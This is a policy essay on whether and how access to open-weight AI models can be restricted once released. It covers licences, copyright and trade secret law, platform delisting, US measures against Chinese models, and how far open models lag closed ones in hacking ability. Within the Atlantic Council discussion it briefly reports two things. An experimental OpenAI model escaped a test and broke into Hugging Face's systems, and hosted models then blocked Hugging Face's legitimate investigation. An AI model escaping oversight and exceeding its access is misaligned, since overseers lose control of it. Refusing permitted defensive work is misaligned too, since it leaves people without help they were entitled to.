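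Weights are also functional. Copyright does not cover a process or method of operation, and weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns an input into an output. A developer could reply that courts protect compiled software, which is also a string of numbers that people cannot read. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software, unlike weights, comes from code a person wrote.

A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. The United States has no separate right in databases, however, and collecting whatever is available on the web involves little creative selection. The inference code is probably copyrighted, but this hardly helps because users can run the weights with other software.

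Lawyers who write model licences share some of these doubts. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* quotes Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation describing a weights file as "basically data". The foundation's OpenMDW 1.1 licence, released in May 2026, grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, so users do not need to know which of them apply. This works for a licence that gives permission, because a user loses nothing if one of the rights turns out not to exist. But a developer that wants to forbid sharing has to prove that it holds a right.

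Without copyright, the developer has a contract only with the person who agreed to the restriction. If an approved researcher posts the weights and a stranger downloads them, the stranger has promised nothing and may not even know about the restriction, because people often re-upload models with the terms changed or left out. In *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley advises companies to check the licensing history of weights they get through an intermediary. A careful company that does this might delete a leaked copy, but someone planning an attack would not.

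Henderson and Lemley describe a similar case, *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), in which Bright Data had collected public information from Facebook and Instagram. The court rejected Meta's claim that this breached its terms because Bright Data could get the information without logging in or having an account subject to those terms.

Even the claim against the original recipient may fail. Federal copyright law overrides state law that creates an equivalent right, and state law governs contracts. Since *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 appeals court decision, many US courts have enforced contracts anyway, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties while copyright binds everyone. Henderson and Lemley see some courts moving away from this view. A promise not to distribute copies is especially likely to be overridden, because control over distribution is one of the main rights that copyright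 gives. Promises to store the weights securely and report a loss are less like copyright, so a developer should include them separately.

Trade secret law may offer more protection, because in the United States it can apply to people who knew, or should have known, that they were getting a secret through a broken promise. The developer has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, and signed agreements with a few recipients would help. But a model that thousands have downloaded is hard to describe as secret, and anyone who finds it after it has spread across the internet has a strong defence.

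Chinese courts have found another basis for a claim in unfair competition law. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports on a dispute over a model that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained to turn selfies into cartoon characters. A company called Yiruike used the model's architecture and parameters without permission. The court refused to apply copyright law but ruled that Yiruike had competed unfairly. In September 2025, China's highest court included a case on model weights among the examples it publishes to guide other judges, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

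This type of claim is useful against people who never promised the developer anything, because the Beijing ruling did not depend on a promise. But the court relied on Douyin's investment and the commercial advantage it had gained from the model. A university that gave its model away might struggle to show a similar interest, especially against a hobbyist who shared the model for free.

### What a successful claim can achieve

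A court can order the leaker to stop sharing the model, but the order will not recover copies that other people have made. The court can also award compensation, which normally covers the developer's own loss. A developer that supplied the model for free may have lost very little, even if the leak endangers the public. The developer and downloader could agree in advance on a sum for any breach, though US courts will refuse to enforce a sum that amounts to a penalty.

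Denying a researcher or institution access to future models is cheaper than going to court, but it does not deter someone who wants only one model.

Developers have also been reluctant to sue. Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had sought money or a court order for a breach of its model terms, though some had suspended accounts. Stability AI's terms forbid uses of Stable Diffusion that harass or exploit people, yet many people have used such models to make sexual images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney, not a developer, sued the owners of websites that used open models for this.

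Military use of Llama shows that a developer can do little even when it knows who broke its terms. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported on a paper by six researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Separately, researchers at a state aviation company had used Llama 2 to work on electronic warfare.

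It is unclear how useful ChatBIT was. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) judged that it had performed well in demonstrations. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, told Reuters that the 100,000 military dialogues used to fine-tune it were a "drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most language models.

Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised. Meta could identify the researchers because their names were on the paper, but it had no practical way to make a Chinese military institute delete its copy. A California court judgment would probably have changed nothing. Özcan and colleagues cite the case as evidence that the technical availability of weights matters more than the licence.

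The researchers who built ChatBIT broke a restriction on how Llama 2 could be used, but the licence allowed redistribution. A ban on sharing would have faced the same problem in court. It might have delayed the researchers if Meta had also limited who could download the model, but they would have needed only one leaked copy.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators prohibit harmful uses than leave developers to do it through contracts. They worry that enforceable private terms would also let companies block competitors and discourage legitimate research. A statute could similarly restrict sharing by forbidding anyone to distribute a listed model outside an approved group. It would bind third parties as well as the original recipients, and it would not depend on copyright. In the United States, it would have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

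California's AI Transparency Act already requires contract terms for a different purpose. Developers must make licensees preserve a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A similar law on sharing models could require developers to report a leak to the regulator by a fixed deadline, so that a company as unconcerned as Mistral could not decide on its own to take no action.

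## Restricting a model that has already been downloaded

When an approved user leaks a restricted model, the developer at least knows who had it first, but a developer who released a model to everyone has no list of the people who downloaded it. Suppose a developer publishes a language model under an open-source licence, and six weeks later testers find that it gives real help with making a pathogen. The regulator asks that new users be required to identify themselves and explain why they want the model before they can download it from the official page.

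A gate on the official page will turn away people who look for the model only there. It will also interrupt software that fetches the model from that page each time it starts, until the software's owner gets approval. Some modified versions are small files of changes that users apply to the original weights, so a newcomer who finds one still needs to get the original. But the gate does not affect complete copies elsewhere.

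### The copies a new gate misses

People who downloaded the model during the six weeks still have it. Nobody had to fill in a form, so the developer has a download count but no names. The count is also a poor estimate of how many people have the model, because one automated server can download it hundreds of times and a single download can serve a whole company. For example, National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen family had passed one billion downloads by mid-2026, which is clearly not the number of people who have a copy.

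Any of these people can post the model again. The developer can put new terms on the official page, but people who got the model under the old licence can normally go on sharing it. When Meta asked GitHub and Hugging Face to act against copies of LLaMA, it could at least argue that it had never offered the model to the public, but the developer in this example can't make that argument.

Modified versions multiply quickly if a model is popular. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face in March. Many will be harmless, such as versions compressed or adapted to another language. However, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face now lists over 6,000 models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests, up from about 600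 in 2024. These come from many original models, and some have good uses. For example, police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks, and security researchers use them to test defences.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that users don't need the skill to alter a model themselves, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone. If the developer later restricts access to the original, which still has its safeguards, the easiest version to download may be one without them.

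Copies also move beyond the regulator's reach. A US agency has little power over ModelScope, a Chinese hosting platform, and BitTorrent has no operator to receive an order.

A model's size affects how many private copies exist. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Singh, *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*). At two bytes each, the parameters take up 5.6 terabytes, almost seven times the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, so few individuals will keep a working copy at home. A small speech model, by contrast, fits on an ordinary laptop.

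### Microsoft's removal of VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, a model that turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. Eleven days later, it tried to restrict the model by removing the code. According to a notice in *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's GitHub page, the company had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The notice doesn't describe those uses, but the page warns elsewhere that realistic synthetic speech can help with impersonation and fraud.

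Users had backed up the project by 4 September, the day before the date on the notice. Their copy still includes working code, and they have added support for fine-tuning the model to new voices.

Microsoft also left the smaller model's weights available on Hugging Face, where its *VibeVoice* collection still listed them in July 2026, with about 35,100 downloads. The model is called VibeVoice-1.5B, but the listing gives it about 3 billion parameters, which would take up roughly 6 gigabytes. A programmer can rewrite the code that Microsoft withdrew, but the weights are expensive to replace.

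A larger version, with 7 billion parameters, came out the day after the first release. It is not in Microsoft's current list of VibeVoice models, but people can still get it from an account that isn't Microsoft's, as *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, which Bezzam converted to work with the popular Transformers software library. Nearly a year after the removal, the larger model was arguably easier to use than when Microsoft offered it.

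Microsoft (2025) said in another version of the notice, preserved in a user's copy of the page, that it had disabled the project until it was confident that misuse was "no longer possible". No developer could meet that standard once other people had the files. In the notice now on its page, Microsoft says only that it removed the code.

Microsoft had more control over the next model. In December 2025 it released VibeVoice-Realtime, which comes with a set of ready-made voices in a format meant to reduce the risk of deepfakes. Anyone who wants a custom voice has to contact the team. By July 2026 this model had about 649,000 downloads on Hugging Face, more than 18 times as many as the older model. The figures suggest that the restriction didn't deter many users, but they don't prove that people prefer a restricted model, because this one is also smaller and faster.

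It is unknown whether the removal reduced misuse. Microsoft has published no evidence either way, though some would-be fraudsters may have given up when they found the code missing.

### What hosting platforms can do

A platform can act against copies that the developer doesn't control. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main points of control that remain after release. The table compares five measures.

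| Measure | What it reliably stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Gate the official page | Unapproved downloads from that page | Every copy elsewhere |
| Delist the model, by removing its page and files | All new downloads from that page | Re-uploads under other names, other platforms and torrents |
| Match identical files | Exact copies that anyone uploads to the platform | Copies that someone has changed or converted |
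| Detect derivatives | Modified versions whose makers are open about the original | Versions whose makers hide it |
| Refuse commercial hosting | Use by customers who depend on that host to run the model | Users with their own hardware, and hosts in other countries |

A platform can recognize exact copies of a file by their hash, a short code calculated from everything in the file. Different files almost never have the same hash, so the platform can block exact copies automatically with practically no risk of blocking anything else. But changing just one of a model's billions of numbers produces a different hash. Bezzam's converted version of VibeVoice would probably get past a block on Microsoft's original files, even though Bezzam converted it for convenience and not to avoid detection.

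Detecting derivatives is harder. The simplest evidence is the model's page, where the uploader can name the original. A platform can also read the configuration files, which describe the model's architecture. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese company Rakuten launched in March 2026. People who inspected its configuration files found it was built on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.

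Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can edit its page and configuration files. The platform would then have to check the weights themselves for similarities to the original or for a watermark. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that people can defeat both methods with some effort.

False matches are also a problem at this scale. If a detector wrongly matched 1% of 200,000 unrelated models, staff would have to review those 2,000 matches, or the platform would delete the work of people who had never used the dangerous model.

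Once a platform has correctly identified a model as a derivative of a dangerous one, it still has to decide whether to delist it before testing it. Singapore's national language model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. If testers found a dangerous ability in the version of Qwen it uses, Sea-Lion might have the same ability, or further training might have weakened it. It is safer to delist all derivatives at once and restore those that pass a test, but fairer to their developers to test first. The platform should delist first if a model could help someone cause a pandemic, but for a lesser danger it should probably give developers a short deadline to respond.

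Refusing commercial hosting affects companies most. Many don't want to run models themselves, so they pay a cloud company to do it. Airbnb, for instance, said it used a limited number of Chinese open models and only through approved US-based providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. If those providers dropped a model, Airbnb would have to replace the model or change its own way of working.

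The measure is less reliable when a customer rents a bare server and loads a private copy of the model. The cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but it may not know which model is running. To find out, it would have to inspect the customer's files, and many customers would object.

Platforms also have to be willing to act. The European Commission's powers over models usually don't cover hosts, so Hugging Face would mostly be applying its own rules. People who publish altered models are preparing for stricter rules. WXXI News reports that the developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards is working to keep the tool available in case platforms take the altered models down.

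### The US proposals on Chinese models

In 2026 the US government debated several ways to put pressure on hosts and users of Chinese open-weight models in general, not models that had failed a safety test. Officials worried about espionage, dependence on China, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. They accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable this way to build Kimi K3. The proposals are still useful to a regulator because they would apply to models that people have already downloaded.

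Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have required companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. Officials who opposed more regulation blocked it, along with other plans from that year. By July 2026, support for restrictions was growing again. Kimi K3 had just come out, and some of the opponents had left the White House.

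No host can guarantee that a model is secure, so the order could have effectively banned hosting. It would also have fit the pathogen example poorly. If a customer used a hosted model to design a virus, there might be no security breach for which the host was liable. A regulator concerned about misuse would need to make hosts responsible for something they can control, such as checking customers or refusing dangerous requests.

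Another idea was trade blacklisting through the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US companies may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. In *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, Stan (2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding these firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction or blacklist Chinese companies that illegally copied American models.

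Axios' source expected a listing to effectively cut off US access. The legal basis for that is less clear, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads weights that DeepSeek has already published sends it nothing. A listing would probably discourage US use mostly by making lawyers cautious, and it would make it harder for DeepSeek to get American chips for its next model.

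Senior officials also discussed forbidding US cloud companies to do business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. After much of the technology industry protested, the administration turned to making American open models more competitive. Its framework for testing models before release states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

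By November, officials were considering a milder measure. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to require companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use. The government might have had to make a similar disclosure, since one of its websites had used a Qwen model to help people search proposed regulations.

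Two House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, went further on 20 November. They had spent seven months investigating the use of Chinese models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their report, by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the US economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

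Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the chairs' main recommendations, which are to bar Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and prohibit spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. The government had already banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems in October.

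A contract rule is easier to enforce than a ban because the government doesn't have to find every copy of the model. Contractors have to confirm that they comply, and they can lose business if they lie. A rule about what the government buys is also less open to constitutional challenge than a ban on sharing files. Outlook India quotes two analysts who thought procurement rules were more workable than an outright ban for similar reasons.

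The rule would be hardest to apply to derivatives. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a contractor whose programmers use Cursor might be using a Chinese model without knowing it. The rule would have to define how much further training turns a Chinese model into an American one, or else cover every descendant of a Chinese model, however remote.

The chairs compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison is only partly convincing because a company can replace a model without removing physical equipment, although it may have to rebuild and retest the products that depend on the model. But a copy of Qwen is harder for an inspector to find than a Huawei antenna,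 because it can be stored on any server.

None of the broader proposals was in force as of early December, but they had some effect. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

### Whether controls on hosts and large users still matter

The strongest argument for such controls is that most people use the copy that is easiest to get. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the government to ban models that fail a safety assessment, whether open or closed. MacCarthy argues that people would usually have to get a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a large company's cloud, and both are subject to US law. The ban would push the model underground, and ordinary companies and users would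 not want to get it there. Governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material, even though some people break those laws.

MacCarthy underestimates how many people would have a copy before the ban. MacCarthy's argument is much stronger for a model the size of Kimi K3, because people who have the files still need somewhere to run them. An attacker might have to rent dozens of powerful chips from a company that keeps records. If a model is dangerous because it finds flaws in software, a few months of reduced access also give companies time to fix some of those flaws.

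Opponents such as the reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argue in reply that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* adds that nobody knows how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, or to an American derivative on a host in Europe. A large company can pay lawyers to answer such questions, but a start-up may have to give up a model it could lawfully have kept.

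Banning a model that has already been downloaded can also hurt defenders. The Atlantic Council describes a recent incident in which an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted AI models, but they blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. If such a model had been banned, a company in Hugging Face's position would have had to do without it, while an attacker would probably have kept a private copy.

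The balance between these arguments depends on how a model causes harm. If it writes insecure code or has a hidden flaw, the damage grows with the number of people who use it. Getting Airbnb, Cursor and the big cloud companies to drop it would prevent much of the harm, even if thousands of hobbyists kept their copies. If a model could help one person start a pandemic, controls on large users such as Airbnb would do very little, because they would not use it to make a virus. The regulator would need to concentrate on platforms, cloud companies and the companies that make DNA to order.

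Strict rules for hosts can also backfire. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that if the government scares the largest cloud companies away from Chinese models, start-ups will turn to "sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Those providers are less likely to check their customers or cooperate with investigators. For a dangerous model already in circulation, a regulator may do better to delist the download but let reputable companies keep hosting the model if they verify customers, keep logs and block requests for the dangerous ability. Legitimate users would then have little reason to look for an unrestricted copy.

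## Benefits and costs of partial restriction

Restricting access to a model is worthwhile only if it changes what attackers can do. If they can cause the same damage with another free model, the restriction mostly inconveniences honest users. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to judge this by assessing a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with whatever people could use instead, such as a web search, older software or a closed model.

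### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how they would do it and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences, perhaps with the same models.
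6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged the risk of helping attackers find software flaws to be low as of 2024, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully attacked software this way with an open model. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and some of these models ran on a phone. They thought it was too late to stop general image models from spreading, but that a crackdown on versions tailored to this abuse was feasible and warranted.

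They also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found six incomplete. On biological weapons, they cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information.

Some of these judgments are now outdated. The judgment about software flaws was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders, but closed models can now carry out complete attacks on simulated company networks.

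*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) disputes the assumption that amateurs would fail to make a biological weapon for lack of hands-on skill. In April 2026 SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its knowledge tests. The results were less conclusive when the model had to carry out tasks. High scores make the assumption that amateurs would fail less convincing, but they don't show how many more people could make a weapon.

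Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method for assessing marginal risk doesn't weigh the risks of openness against the benefits, so a regulator that finds a high marginal risk still has to decide whether a restriction is worthwhile.

### Who a gate stops, delays or misses

A regulator can apply the same reasoning to a restriction by asking what each kind of person would do when faced with it. The table assumes that the restriction starts before the first release.

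| Who wants the model | Likely effect of the gate | What they can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| A casual misuser with little skill | Stops many of them | A weaker open model |
| A criminal group with some skill and money | Delays it until a copy leaks or a comparable model appears | Other open models, perhaps several working together |
| A hostile state | Very little | Its own model, or stolen weights |
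| An honest user who can't pass the checks | Stops or delays them | A hosted service or a foreign open model |

The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly expects restrictions on weights to raise costs for less capable attackers but to do very little against anyone who can pay for a training run or steal a model (*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, 2026).

The criminal group is the hardest case to judge, because the value of the gate depends on how soon a substitute arrives.

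### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual measure is the lag between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate for hacking, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some suited to novices and others to people with ten years' experience. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged by four to seven months, compared with six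 to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Other estimates concern general ability. Epoch AI averages results from many tests, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days between the release of an open model and that of the first public closed model with the same score.

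| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, leading open models in mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
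| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |

General ability is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag in the table, at 64 days, but its developer, Moonshot, had removed hacking-related data from its training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Its lag in hacking is therefore probably longer.

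An average can also hide a dangerous success. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the British and American institutes' joint tests of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. Given 41 known flaws in a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

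Yet Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts. A real attacker can keep trying, and each attempt is cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that attacks on a well-run company would succeed as often.

There is less evidence on biology. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

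The lag may be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, because their developers have less access to advanced chips and find it harder to train on American models' answers. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a longer lag would give defenders more time.

### What a gate on one open model buys

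These figures show how long a closed model's developer can keep an ability from downloaders by withholding the weights. But a regulator that wants to gate an open model needs to know how soon an ungated open model will match it.

That can take much less than four months. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in mid-June 2026. Kimi K3 then beat it on both hacking tests that the British and American institutes ran, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Even a perfect gate on GLM-5.2 would have delayed access to that level of hacking ability by only about six weeks. In November, Moonshot and the French company Mistral published the weights of strong new models in the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

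Gates on all comparable models would stay effective longer, but several governments would have to require them. China may be moving in that direction. In October 2026 it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, along with limits on tools that find software flaws. Moonshot has said it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If these limits hold, there will be fewer substitutes for a hacking-capable model gated in America or Europe.

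A biological model trained on unpublished laboratory data may have none at all, so a gate on it could last for years.

### When delay is worth having

AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders. Any delay prevents the harm that attackers would have done in the meantime, but it has a lasting benefit only if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses.

As an invented example, suppose companies fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every two months. After t months, the share still vulnerable is 0.5^(t/2). If they instead fix half every three years, the share is 0.5^(t/36).

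| Delay | Still vulnerable if half are fixed every 2 months | Still vulnerable if half are fixed every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 59% | 97% |
| 4 months | 25% | 93% |
| 10 months | 3% | 82% |

When fixes are quick, a four-month delay leaves eight times as many systems exposed as a ten-month delay. Defenders are mostly unprepared after either delay if fixes are slow.

Cryptography shows the benefit of delay. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. Newer encryption standards do not share the weaknesses, so defenders know what to install. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.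 The longer it takes somebody else to find the same weaknesses, the more organisations can switch, although a hospital or a small bank will probably take longer than an AI company.

Companies may need to act similarly fast to defend against automated hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-protected simulated network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run with the newest model took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

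If open models stay four to seven months behind, people may be able to download one with this ability by mid-2027. This is a rough guess, because AISI cautions that it can't predict from its estimate whether open models will repeat the closed models' latest jumps. AISI also tested the models with their safeguards off, on a network with no human defenders.

A delay of a few months helps much less against a new virus. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that capable models could help people turn a pandemic virus into a weapon quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. A four-month restriction would end long before new vaccines or better ventilation were ready. It might still prevent an attack during those months, but a regulator worried about pandemics should look for lasting controls, such as excluding hazardous data from training or never releasing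 the weights.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3's launch in July 2026 led some US officials to consider action against Chinese open models. On 24 July technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it.

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. Competition lowers prices, and customers can keep their data on their own machines without depending on one supplier. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can reliably trace or reverse modified versions. But they want defenders to have models as capable as the attackers', and they think relying on a few closed models would create single points of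 failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

Most of these benefits would remain under a light restriction, such as an identity check before download. A company that has identified itself can still run the model privately and adapt it. Hosted access would take away much more, because the customer would again depend on a supplier. The demand that harm be demonstrated before access is restricted is harder to reconcile with any control on weights, because thousands of people may have copies by the time someone demonstrates the harm.

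The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the point about defenders, because the company turned to an open model after closed ones blocked its investigation. Verified access to the weights could have met the same need if it had been arranged in advance, but it would have been little use if the company had had to wait weeks for approval during the attack.

Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote in a reply on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei thinks stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that copy models on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open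 or closed. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei agrees with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition, but does not agree that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei wants to settle that question by testing, and accepts that testing would work only if it were global and China took part.

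The reply does not say what should happen to an open model that fails its test. A partial access control would be one answer. Mishcon de Reya favours something similar for professional work. Its lawyers and security testers use open models for confidential documents and for authorised attacks that commercial models refuse to assist with. The firm would like "tiered access with real accountability".

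Both camps have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's main closed-model rivals, also held back at first but later signed.

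### Whether restriction sends users to foreign models

*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, argues that restricting access to a particular model does not control access to the same abilities elsewhere. Its main example is Mythos, a closed model that Anthropic made available to a small group of organisations in April 2026 so that they could fix software flaws before attackers found them. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, reported comparable results on the same software by running several older open models together.

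This is good evidence that skilled people can sometimes do without the restricted model. But the firms may have had an easier task than Mythos, since they were searching software in which Mythos had already found serious flaws. Three months later, Kimi K3 failed to produce any exploits of the most serious kind, which suggests that open models had not caught up in general.

R Street's other argument is about honest users. It thinks the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June, after the US order against foreign users, helped Chinese developers and showed customers that the US government could shut off American AI. It argues that a developer in Jakarta or Nairobi will use whatever is available. R Street also notes that China may restrict its own best models, which would leave such developers with fewer alternatives.

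Some customers did reconsider. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music start-up, told the newspaper Dawn that losing Fable was a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. Dawn also reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, where the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June.

Anthropic received the order on 12 June, so it probably did not cause much of this fall. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on research by the analyst firm RedMonk, puts Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter at 4.5% in early 2025 and 63% in the first week of July 2026. These figures are third-hand, because RedMonk took them from another institute, but such a large rise must have started well before the order.

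Price is an obvious alternative explanation. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch, since the service is designed for switching between models. Daily figures would be more informative, because if the order drove people away, usage of Chinese models should have jumped after 12 June and perhaps dropped when Fable returned on 1 July.

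Even clear proof that users switched models in June would be weak evidence of how they would respond to gated downloads. The order cut off a hosted service without warning, whereas users have far less reason to leave if most of them can get approved for a download within a day. The figures also do not separate attackers from other users. If honest users move to a foreign model while attackers struggle to replace the restricted one, the gate has a commercial cost but still improves security.

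### People who cannot safely identify themselves

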